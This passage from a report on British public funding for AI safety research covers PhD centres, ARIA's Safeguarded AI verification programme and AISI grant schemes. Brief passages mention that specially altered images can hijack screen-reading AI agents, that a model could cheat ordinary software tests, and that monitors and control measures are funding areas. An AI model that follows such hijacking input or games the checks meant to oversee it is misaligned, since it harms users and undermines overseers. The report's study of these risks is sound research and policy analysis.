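If the best graduates join American companies, British taxpayers may be paying to train those companies' staff. The doctoral centres encourage links with industry. Edinburgh's language centre listed Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its partners. The King's and Imperial centre says more than 200 industry partners attended its 2026 showcase, where they could meet "emerging talent".

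Graduates who join a foreign company do not necessarily leave Britain. DeepMind belongs to Google but has its headquarters in London, so a graduate who works there pays British taxes and can later move to a university or the government. Some of the AI Security Institute's staff came to government this way. A graduate who does safety research in California may still reduce a risk to people in Britain, but that benefit is hard to measure and would not help a British regulator recruit.

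Doctorates are cheap enough that funding them might be worthwhile even if many graduates leave safety work or Britain. Suppose half of the 65 students at King's and Imperial go into safety work, and two-thirds of those stay in Britain. The centre would have added about 22 specialists, at a cost to UKRI of £300,000 each. If half of them would have found other funding for similar training, the cost per additional specialist doubles to £600,000, which is still less than a seventh of the cost of a Global fellowship. These retention rates are invented, and UKRI would need to follow its graduates for several years to measure the real ones.

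### Skills that also make AI more capable

Like safety research, the skills that a safety doctorate teaches can make AI more capable. Someone who can find errors in AI-written code, for example, can help a company sell a better coding assistant. If companies pay more for capabilities work, public money for safety training may speed up the development of the systems that safety researchers are worried about.

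Safety doctorates probably add little to the total number of AI researchers, because many of the students would have entered the field anyway. Muggleton said that companies were approaching students at Imperial before they finished their degrees. A doctorate can, however, change which problems students know and care about, and whom they know. Four years among people who study reward hacking should make a student more likely to notice it in a product. This effect is plausible, but counting the PhDs awarded would not reveal it.

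Graduates also need somewhere to do safety work. Of the six speakers at the 2026 retreat, at least two had received public funding for research after their doctorates. Without publicly funded posts, a graduate who wants to stay in safety may have to join an AI company or leave the field. If a council funds only the doctorate, much of its value therefore depends on whether the graduate finds a post elsewhere. The council may get more from funding a postdoctoral post for someone it has already trained than from funding one more student.

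### Four years in a fast-moving field

A doctorate takes four years, and setting up a centre adds time before the first student arrives. The King's and Imperial centre came from a 2018 funding round. Its first students started in 2019 and were due to finish in 2023, and its fifth cohort should finish in 2027. If York's centre follows the usual timetable, students who join in 2028 will graduate in 2032.

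AI is changing much faster than that. METR (November 2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend held for four more years, the length would double about 13 times, making the tasks about 10,000 times longer. Nobody can be confident that it will hold that long, but even a far slower trend would mean that a student starting today will graduate into a field where AI does much of what a junior researcher does now.

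Students contribute well before they graduate, which answers part of this objection. Jazon Szabo, who joined the King's and Imperial centre in 2019, presented a paper on value alignment and norms in September 2020. Students can also change direction, as the centre's cohorts did when language models spread. And if AI systems come to do most safety research, people will still have to decide whether to trust the results. They should be wary of relying on a model's assessment of whether similar models are safe. A doctorate teaches people to check such evidence, although checking may require fewer, more experienced people than doing the research.

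Short fellowships offer a faster route, usually giving people with technical backgrounds a few months of supervised work on a safety project. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine programmes, including some for policy and journalism. Clay found that most of the former fellows working in AI safety are at non-profit organisations, and that over 10 per cent of fellows went on to another fellowship. The data cover only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay had to judge which of their jobs counted as safety, but the results suggest that these programmes mainly supply staff to organisations other than universities. Universities still normally expect a doctorate from anyone they hire to supervise students.

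Whether to fund PhDs or retrain people from other fields depends partly on how soon a funder expects dangerous AI systems. If they are 15 years away, today's PhD students could be leading research groups by then. If they are three years away, a new student will not finish in time, and the money would do more good retraining physicists, mathematicians and software engineers who already have most of the skills. A funder who is unsure has reason to pay for both, and could start by offering postdoctoral researchers in neighbouring fields a year's salary to move into safety.

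## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a government body outside UKRI that funds research that ordinary grant competitions tend not to fund. The government modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency. The 2022 Act that created ARIA allows it to favour research with a high risk of failure. ARIA supports the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, but its own main AI safety programme is Safeguarded AI. This £59 million programme began in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety.

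### A director in place of a panel

ARIA starts by hiring programme directors, whereas EPSRC relies on panels to rank proposals. Each director chooses an area that looks important and neglected, sets a goal, and picks projects that together could reach it. The projects can be at universities, companies or charities, and ARIA pays up to 100 per cent of their costs, more than a research council normally does.

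The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented a cryptocurrency and worked at Twitter. EPSRC normally gives grants only to people employed by universities and similar institutions, so he could not easily have applied for one. Dalrymple wrote in his programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that few people worked on safety guarantees because most thought them impossible, or too slow and costly to compete with ordinary AI. Reviewers who shared those doubts would probably have rejected his proposal. As a director, he could design each part of the programme to test one of these doubts.

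| Original part | Doubt it was meant to test | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (theory and software) | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system could not compete on performance | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | ARIA turned it towards cybersecurity in 2026 |

Dalrymple thought the programme would be worthwhile if any one of the three parts succeeded. He also expected to change the theory teams' work every few months, or even monthly.

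### From a world model to a proof

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them. If a test finds a fault, they know the system is unsafe, but if it finds none, they learn little about the situations nobody tried. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a method based on formal verification, like that in the TAS programme, with three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
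2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

For example, a specification might limit the chance that an AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Dalrymple's plan used a limit of one in 10,000:

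P(harm with the AI system, but none without it) < 10⁻⁴

A system that did nothing would pass, so its designers also need a separate target for performance.

Dalrymple wanted some AI models to help engineers write the world model and the specification, with people checking every change, and other models to search for a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a simple program can check it step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because an AI system could go into use only after passing the check.

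He hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. He estimated that this would appeal to them only if the method made the world safe enough within 15 years and, in the meantime, provided more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### A controller for a power grid

Britain's electricity grid runs at about 50 hertz, and its operator normally has to keep the frequency within half a hertz of that. Imagine an AI system that does this by charging and discharging batteries. In a very simplified world model, *x* is the gap between the actual frequency and 50 hertz, and one second later the gap is:

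*x* + *u* + *d*

Here *u* is the controller's correction and *d* is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The world model assumes that *d* is never more than 0.1 hertz in either direction. The specification requires *x* to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the controller always corrects half the gap, so *u* = −*x*/2. The next gap is then *x*/2 + *d*, which is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 hertz. If the frequency is safe now, it will be safe in one second, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. The proof covers infinitely many situations, which testing cannot do.

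If disturbances could reach 0.3 hertz, the next gap might be 0.55 hertz and the proof would fail. The designers would then need a better controller, such as one that corrects the whole gap at once, or evidence that such large disturbances are very rare.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The devices would learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. To address this, the team is writing safety specifications, a series of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

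A simpler backup controller can make a large neural network safer to use, even if nobody can verify the network completely. Before each action, a monitor checks that the backup could return the grid to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The proof then needs to cover only the next step or two.

### Who received the money

ARIA's first call, for theory, offered £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 winning projects. UK universities lead 13 of them, including three at Oxford and two at UCL. Universities in Estonia and Italy lead three more, and the other six are outside universities, two of them led by independent researchers. If the whole £3.5 million went to these projects, they received about £160,000 each on average, less than a fifth of the average EPSRC award in 2022–23.

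Many of the theorists use category theory, a branch of mathematics useful for describing how systems fit together. They want engineers to be able to join separate models, for example to show how a lockdown during an epidemic could change demand for electricity. The research councils had already supported some of the researchers. Radu Calinescu of York, who leads a project on verifying systems that involve chance, had worked on both Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK. ARIA was therefore drawing partly on expertise built with other public money.

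Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and £5.4 million for about ten teams to study possible applications. ARIA chose nine teams for the applications work, two of them led by Oxford. A team at HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

### How the programme changed

ARIA first changed the programme in 2024, when it brought the applications call forward in response to public feedback. Dalrymple wanted the teams studying real uses to explain their needs to the other teams before those teams had built much.

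The largest grant was to be £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do all the machine learning work. ARIA wanted strong security and governance because the results could also help people misuse AI. It paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months, and let anyone else apply by 1 October 2025 (ARIA).

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants, the officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

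In early 2026 ARIA also dropped its plan to fund trials of AI controllers in physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Showing a safer way to use a powerful model reduces the danger less if anyone can use the model directly. ARIA let existing application projects finish but focused new ones on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director.

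Ammann's new plan, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moved the £18 million to theory and software, which ARIA now calls tooling. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code in Android phones. These projects get an average of £2.75 million each, about 17 times as much as a typical theory project.

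The earlier calls for theory, software and applications, the cybersecurity grants and the money redirected to tooling add up to about £63 million, more than the programme's £59 million. ARIA must therefore have spent less than it advertised on at least one of them, or counted some of the money twice.

The new projects work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will attack the software they produce. The call is still open, and ARIA considers applications every quarter, although it may fund nobody in a given round. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million (Innovate UK Business Connect), so the call suits an established group better than a researcher seeking a first grant.

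### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

A proof about the grid is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve people, bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. For example, engineers verified some of the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

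Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, made a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the method moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He also thought that even small language models were far too large to verify.

Power grids can also fail in ways their modellers did not expect. In August 2019, two large British generators failed almost simultaneously after a lightning strike, and about a million customers lost power. A proof that assumed only one large generator would fail at a time would have been correct but would not have prevented the power cut.

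Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. The simple grid model predicts only that the next disturbance will be no larger than 0.1 hertz. Designers can make such a model safer by allowing for larger disturbances. But if they allow for everything conceivable, no controller may be able to pass, or the only one that does may be too cautious to be useful.

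Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* in each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, the guarantee is 99.6 per cent for an hour, 92 per cent for a day and 55 per cent for a week. These are lower bounds, so the system may be much safer. Because the guarantee weakens over time, there is good reason to monitor the system and keep a backup controller ready. Someone must also estimate *ε*, which is hardest for rare events because there is so little data on them.

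Another of their replies is that any AI system that can carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every dangerous action. The system's knowledge may also be buried in a neural network that nobody can check.

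Ammann accepts that the method is a poor fit for chatbots, because their conversations can be about anything. She recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, including power grids and supply chains. The critics and the programme's leaders therefore disagree more about how many important physical systems engineers can model than about chatbots.

The move to cybersecurity largely avoids that disagreement. A program is already a set of symbols, so its world model can be much simpler, although it still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. DARPA's HACMS programme provided earlier evidence that the approach works. It used verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Such proofs were too labour-intensive for most organisations, but AI may greatly reduce the work.

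### One director's judgement

Safeguarded AI got started because ARIA had discretion over what it funded. A research council probably would not have let a software engineer direct £59 million towards an idea that most experts considered impractical, and no company was waiting to pay for the theory. The same discretion let ARIA stop a competition in a couple of conversations instead of giving £18 million to a project its own director no longer wanted. But any bidders ARIA had not paid would have lost the work they put into their applications.

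Dalrymple began with a plan that covered up to 15 years, but within about two years ARIA had moved to eight-week sprints. He argued that if AI is going to change society sooner, safety research has to produce results sooner. His argument is reasonable, but a funder could use it to abandon any slow project whenever AI advances. Cybersecurity also has more paying customers than the original theoretical work did, so companies might have funded some of the new work anyway.

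The argument depends on forecasts, and Dalrymple's first one was wrong. He said every leading model released over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA then cancelled almost a third of the programme's spending plan because of his new forecast. Events so far have supported the new forecast. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

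ARIA will publish its tools freely, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. He thinks this would benefit both sides, because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary software test. But the same training could also make models more capable in general, as with learning from human preferences. One director's view of that trade-off has shaped the whole programme.

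ARIA cancelled the trials before they could succeed or fail, so the claim that critics doubted most remains largely untested. Even a failed trial of a verified controller on a real grid would have taught engineers something about the limits of world models. Everyone who approved the changes worked for ARIA, and the new director had helped design the original programme. An outside reviewer might have asked them to keep at least one physical trial. ARIA is considering extensions for a few of the application teams, which could still provide one.

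## Grants from the AI Security Institute, run with the research councils

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, advises ministers on the models' risks, and funds outside researchers. In its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI set the subject and chose the winners, while EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the competition.

The government announced the scheme at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, named Shahar Avin as the scheme's leader. He was seconded from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had sent evidence to the MPs' inquiry in 2016.

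### Protecting what surrounds the model

Systemic AI safety means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, courts, banks and power networks. AISI contrasts it with model safety, which tries to make the AI itself less dangerous. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to show the difference. Helping people to trust legitimate material, even while AI models remain unreliable, was in scope, but retraining a model to answer more accurately was not.

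AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives cyberattacks as another example. AISI's testers measure how much a model could help an attacker, while a systemic project would look for weaknesses in the infrastructure and ways to repair them. Such repairs protect the infrastructure whichever model the attacker uses, including a freely downloadable one. ARIA gave a similar reason when it turned Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity.

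### From 300 applications to 20 grants

Applications opened in October 2024. The first phase had £4 million for about 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Universities, companies, charities and public bodies could all apply. The project leader had to be in the UK, but up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad.

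More than 300 teams applied, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which went to a panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. AISI picked 20. The success rate was less than 7 per cent, about a quarter of EPSRC's in 2022–23.

In *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, AISI said it would weigh the programme's objectives as well as the panel's recommendations when choosing what to fund. EPSRC normally funds proposals in ranked order, but AISI could skip a strong proposal if it already had two on the same subject. This makes the funded projects more varied but leaves applicants less sure how their proposals will be judged.

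AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. Funders that do this usually accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest, because reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. A lottery can also help an unusual proposal that divides its reviewers.

The timetable in AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* allowed about seven weeks from the deadline to the final decision, compared with the 127 days that UKRI's targeted calls typically took in 2025–26. Applicants gave only a rough budget unless they reached the shortlist. Even so, competing for small grants takes a lot of time. If each application took ten working days, the 300 applications together took about 14 years of one person's time, for grants that would fund little more than 20 years of research.

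Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a health technology company lead the other three. Judging by titles and short descriptions, four projects clearly meet the rule for technical safety research applied earlier to TAS and Responsible AI UK, and another six are borderline. If each received the maximum grant, the four would total £0.8 million and all ten would total £2 million. The other ten projects include training for union workers and a study of how AI in smart glasses and other wearables affects privacy.

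### What three of the projects did

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford study AI agents that operate a computer for their users, for example to send emails or make bank transfers. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi said the team would look for ways to attack such agents, develop tests and work towards certifying them. In machine learning, certification usually means proving that a system withstands every attack of a certain kind. This work is close to model safety, so AISI evidently did not enforce its boundary strictly.

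In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Lukas Aichberger, Bibi and their co-authors showed that specially altered images can hijack an agent that reads the screen. Bibi credits AISI's "Fast Grant", and the scheme was originally called "fast grants". But the paper appeared in March 2025, weeks after the grants were due to start, so the team had probably done most of the work before then. The team also acknowledges support from two Turing AI Fellowships, Austrian public money and more than a dozen companies. AISI's grant may have helped the team to continue, but this paper is weak evidence of what the grant achieved.

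Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, are building AI that helps people with hard choices. Chang, a philosopher, has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If careers in law and medicine were exactly equal for someone torn between them, an extra £100 a year in law would settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. A program that gives each option a single score cannot represent this, since two scores are either equal or one is higher. It might recommend one career when it should ask the user what matters to them. Hawes described the one-year project as "taking the first steps".

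The Turing Institute's project, on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, had the clearest result. In February 2026 the institute published a report on the subject, which is probably the product of the grant because one of the project's leaders, Sam Stockwell, spoke for it. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

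They found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-driven disinformation played a part, including the Southport murders and the Bondi beach attack. The tactics included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts that imitate people, and attempts to corrupt the sources AI models learn from. The count doesn't show how much worse AI made any of these crises, since false rumours also spread without it. The researchers recommended thresholds for when the government should step in, a way to share data quickly with AI companies, and prominent warnings when people ask chatbots about an unfolding event. A team already in post could do this work in a year, and officials could use the advice at once.

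### No sign of a second phase

The UK government promised in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) to invite bids for "more substantial proposals" after the first 20 seed grants. AISI told applicants that a main test of the first phase would be whether it identified promising directions for larger grants. The remaining £4.5 million was to follow in later phases.

There is no public sign that the scheme had a second phase. By mid-2025, AISI's *Grants* page listed it as closed, with its projects under way, and didn't mention another phase. AISI was by then advertising a different programme, the Challenge Fund. Researchers could apply to it for up to £200,000 for work on society's resilience to AI, the same maximum as in the first phase of the earlier scheme.

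Even under the original plan, most projects would have stopped after a year. The £4.5 million would have paid for four or five larger grants if they had averaged £1 million. Continuing only some projects can be a sensible way to spend money, as with the staged reviews of the two new AI laboratories. But without the second phase, the government has paid to learn which ideas work, and that knowledge will go unused unless another funder supports the best projects.

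### Dangers expected within five years

AISI asked for research on weaknesses that advanced AI might expose within two to five years, and said it was "less interested" in highly advanced capabilities that may take much longer to develop. It also wanted results that the government could adopt quickly. Mathematical research on how to control machines far more capable than people would have met neither requirement, and would also have been unsuitable because it studies the model instead of its surroundings.

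The scheme therefore largely excluded research that would take a long time to pay off. But the economists' other reason for public funding, that a company can keep only a small share of the benefit, still applies to research that pays off quickly. For example, a company would earn little from preparing the police for deepfakes after a terror attack, even if the attack came soon. If the benefit in the earlier worked example arrived in three years instead of ten, the company would still value the £1 million project at only £0.38 million and turn it down, while the government would value it at £9 million.

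A short horizon suits an institute that advises ministers, because they can act on a weakness in today's hospitals but not on a theorem about machines that don't exist. It also makes the funder less dependent on long-range forecasts. But a power station or hospital built now will have to cope with whatever AI exists in 2050, and designing in a manual backup is cheaper than adding one later. Some systemic research therefore needs a longer horizon than AISI gave it.

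A five-year horizon also relies on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. If progress is faster than a funder expects, as it was for Dalrymple at ARIA, capabilities the funder set aside as distant may arrive before anyone has studied them.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI launched the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the money would stretch to between 25 and 100 projects. Academics and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas:

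- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model
- control, which lets people monitor an AI system and intervene even when it acts on its own
- alignment
- societal resilience, which continued the subject of the systemic grants

Three of the four concern the AI itself, so the fund was open to much of the technical work that the systemic grants had excluded. For societal resilience, AISI kept its preference for current and near-term systems. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the topics it wanted to fund, including people's emotional dependence on chatbots and the risk that AI agents trading with one another could destabilise financial markets.

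AISI ran this competition without the research councils. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers spent about two weeks helping them improve the full proposal, and AISI then made a decision within four weeks. The whole process should have taken no more than about ten weeks. The help was probably most useful to people who had never written a grant proposal, but it also meant AISI was judging proposals it had helped to shape.

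The fund received more than 100 applications in its first three months. It closed on 1 August 2025, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts. The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, but AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the £5 million it spent, or on what. AISI has been more open about The Alignment Project, a larger international fund launched the same year.

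### Would it have happened anyway?

AISI asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition economists call additionality. The UK government said in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that it would give priority to such work. The aim is to avoid paying for research that a company, a university or another funder would have paid for anyway.

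If a grant makes a project certain to go ahead, the value it adds is *V* × (1 − *p*), where *V* is the value of the project and *p* is the chance that it would have happened without the grant. Suppose two proposals each ask for £150,000:

| Proposal | Value of the research | Chance it happens anyway | Value the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous group, popular subject | £1 million | 80% | £200,000 |
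| New group, neglected subject | £500,000 | 10% | £450,000 |

An ordinary panel would choose the first proposal, because it is the better research. A funder applying the additionality test should choose the second.

Nobody can observe *p*. Applicants know most about their other options, and they have an incentive to say they have none. Reviewers can look for clues, such as whether the team has other grants or the idea has commercial value. But the usual signs of quality, such as a strong record and promising early results, make a project more likely both to succeed and to find money elsewhere. If every other funder has turned a proposal down, the grant would certainly be additional, but those funders may have been right to reject it.

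Many grants also have a partial effect, such as letting a team finish a year sooner or test ten models instead of two. A professor might use a grant for a planned project and spend the freed money on other work, in which case that other work is the grant's real effect. If AISI funds a project that EPSRC would otherwise have funded, EPSRC can fund the next proposal on its list, but AI safety gains only if that proposal is also about safety.

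Some of the Challenge Fund's rules did more to ensure additionality than an applicant's promise could. For example, excluding companies removed many projects with commercial backing. The original payment terms, however, reduced additionality. AISI planned to pay only when a project was complete, so a team needed enough money of its own to do the work first, and such teams are the most likely to manage without a grant. After applicants complained, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. On a one-year grant of £200,000, a small charity would then have to advance about £17,000 at a time instead of the full amount.

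A funder can estimate additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant, by following the applicants it rejected. AISI turned down 62 shortlisted proposals for the systemic grants. If 30 per cent of those teams did the work anyway, that would suggest about 70 per cent of the funded work was additional. The true figure would probably be lower, since the winners were the stronger teams and could more easily have found other money. Drawing lots among proposals of similar quality would remove that bias.

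### What a year can pay for

A postdoctoral researcher on £45,000 costs a university about £60,000 a year with pension and national insurance, and buildings and administration can add as much again. A £200,000 grant therefore pays for one researcher for a year, some of a professor's time, a reasonable amount of computing and perhaps a second researcher part-time.

The 20 systemic projects shared £4 million, an average of £200,000 each, while UKRI spends about £125,000 on a four-year PhD studentship. The same £4 million could have trained 32 doctoral students. But teams had to spend the money within 12 months, so none of them could promise a new student four years of support. Successive grants wouldn't have solved the problem either. Even with a one-in-three chance of renewal each year, a student would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being funded for all four years.

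The short timetable also makes it hard to hire a postdoctoral researcher. AISI planned to choose the systemic projects in mid-January 2025 and start them on 5 February. A university needs several months to advertise a post, interview candidates and wait out the chosen candidate's notice period, and a good candidate may not want to move for a job lasting less than a year. Applicants raised the same problem about The Alignment Project, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In that document, AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly.

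Like the TAS hub's pump-priming awards, these grants therefore favour groups that already employ the right person. The money can keep a researcher in safety work between two longer contracts, or buy a lecturer out of teaching to try a new subject. A year is also long enough to build a test for AI agents or gather early results for a larger bid. An academic in a neighbouring field can use a grant to find out whether to move into AI safety without making a long commitment.

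Other questions take longer to answer, however much money a team has. One of the systemic projects studies how automation affects machine operators' skills. Operators may lose those skills over many years, so a 12-month project can measure their current skills but can't track any decline. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, as airlines do. His designs will prevent accidents only if some organisation keeps investigating after the grant ends.

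A permanent lectureship commits a university for 30 years or more, so a university is unlikely to create one because of a single year's income. It might do so if it expected a steady supply of grants and students in the subject. AISI could have made its seed grants more useful to universities, at little extra cost, by letting teams spend the same £200,000 over two or three years. Teams would then have had time to hire, and could have offered a postdoctoral researcher a contract of the usual length.

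## The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, supports alignment research anywhere in the world, using money from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million and AISI had announced the first 60 projects.

The Alignment Project deals with the AI itself, while the systemic grants mostly dealt with its surroundings. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and long-term results. Its *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from doing harm even when they attempt it, and how to design systems that do not attempt it.

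### Who pays

The fund began with ten named backers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*: AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and three smaller backers joined in February 2026, when AISI announced another £12 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the new money and a fifth of the total.

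The government has not published UKRI's contribution. At the launch, EPSRC's head, Charlotte Deane, spoke of coordinating the council's efforts with AISI's but did not give a sum. Nine other backers contributed to the first £15 million, so UKRI probably gave a few million pounds at most. Backers could contribute computing or venture capital instead of grants, so adding the fund's total to UKRI's own spending on alignment would be misleading.

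The Alignment Project is closer to a shared application process than to a single fund. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each backer to score proposals by its own criteria and set its own terms, although AISI's own grant agreement is fixed. Universities and charities receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital in return for shares.

AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At an assumed £3 an hour for a modern AI processor, the full amount would buy about 1.7 million hours, or about 28,000 for each of the 60 projects. This is enough for many experiments on open models, but less than the 50,000 hours that one Responsible AI UK researcher won on a public supercomputer. The credits also cost Amazon less than their face value, because it is giving away its own product.

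### What a university gets

The Alignment Project pays 100 per cent of eligible costs. On a project with a full economic cost of £450,000, a standard EPSRC grant would leave the university to pay £90,000. The Alignment Project could cover the full amount, but only if every cost is eligible. AISI accepts rent, administration and shared computing only where they directly support the project, and it excludes staff training and equipment meant mainly for later use.

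Projects can last 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year, according to AISI's *How to apply*. Applicants could ask for a later start to allow time for recruitment, which made it easier to hire a postdoctoral researcher than under the systemic grants. The money can also support a PhD student's work during the project, but not a whole four-year doctorate.

The project leader must have an employment contract with the host institution for the length of the grant. If the leader moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. This rule is hardest on early-career researchers, who are the most likely to get a permanent job elsewhere during a project.

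Researchers own any intellectual property they create but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could let every AI developer use a new safety method without paying for it, which would ease Kenneth Arrow's worry about restricted knowledge.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

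| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | More than 800 | – | 100% |
| Full application | 101 | About 13% | About 13% |
| Award | 60 | 59% | 7.5% |

The overall success rate was slightly higher than for the systemic grants but less than a third of EPSRC's in 2022–23. Most of the selection took place at the first stage, when applicants had to send only short statements of the problem, timetable and budget. If such a form takes two days and a full proposal takes ten, rejecting 700 teams at this stage saved them about 25 person-years of work.

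The application forms had up to 1,200 words in their main sections, so 800 of them could contain nearly a million words. AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, so reviewers can't have spent long on each application, even if they started on the early ones before the deadline. Rejected teams received no individual feedback, which is a particular loss for mathematicians or economists new to the subject, who may not know what they got wrong.

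AISI gave each shortlisted team an adviser, called a research sponsor, for about four weeks. Sponsors could comment on the methods, risks and budget but could not sit on the final panel, because AISI did not want them arguing for proposals they had helped to write. But the sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest, so AISI's own researchers had a large influence on the stage that eliminated seven-eighths of them, and the independent panel saw only proposals from the teams that remained.

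Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, about half of EPSRC's average award in 2022–23. The true average grant may be lower. In February, AISI and the government described the £27 million as "available", without saying whether it included Amazon's credits or venture capital. If £5 million was computing, the average cash grant was about £367,000. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described the whole £27 million as awarded, to "over 60" projects.

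### Mathematics, economics and physics

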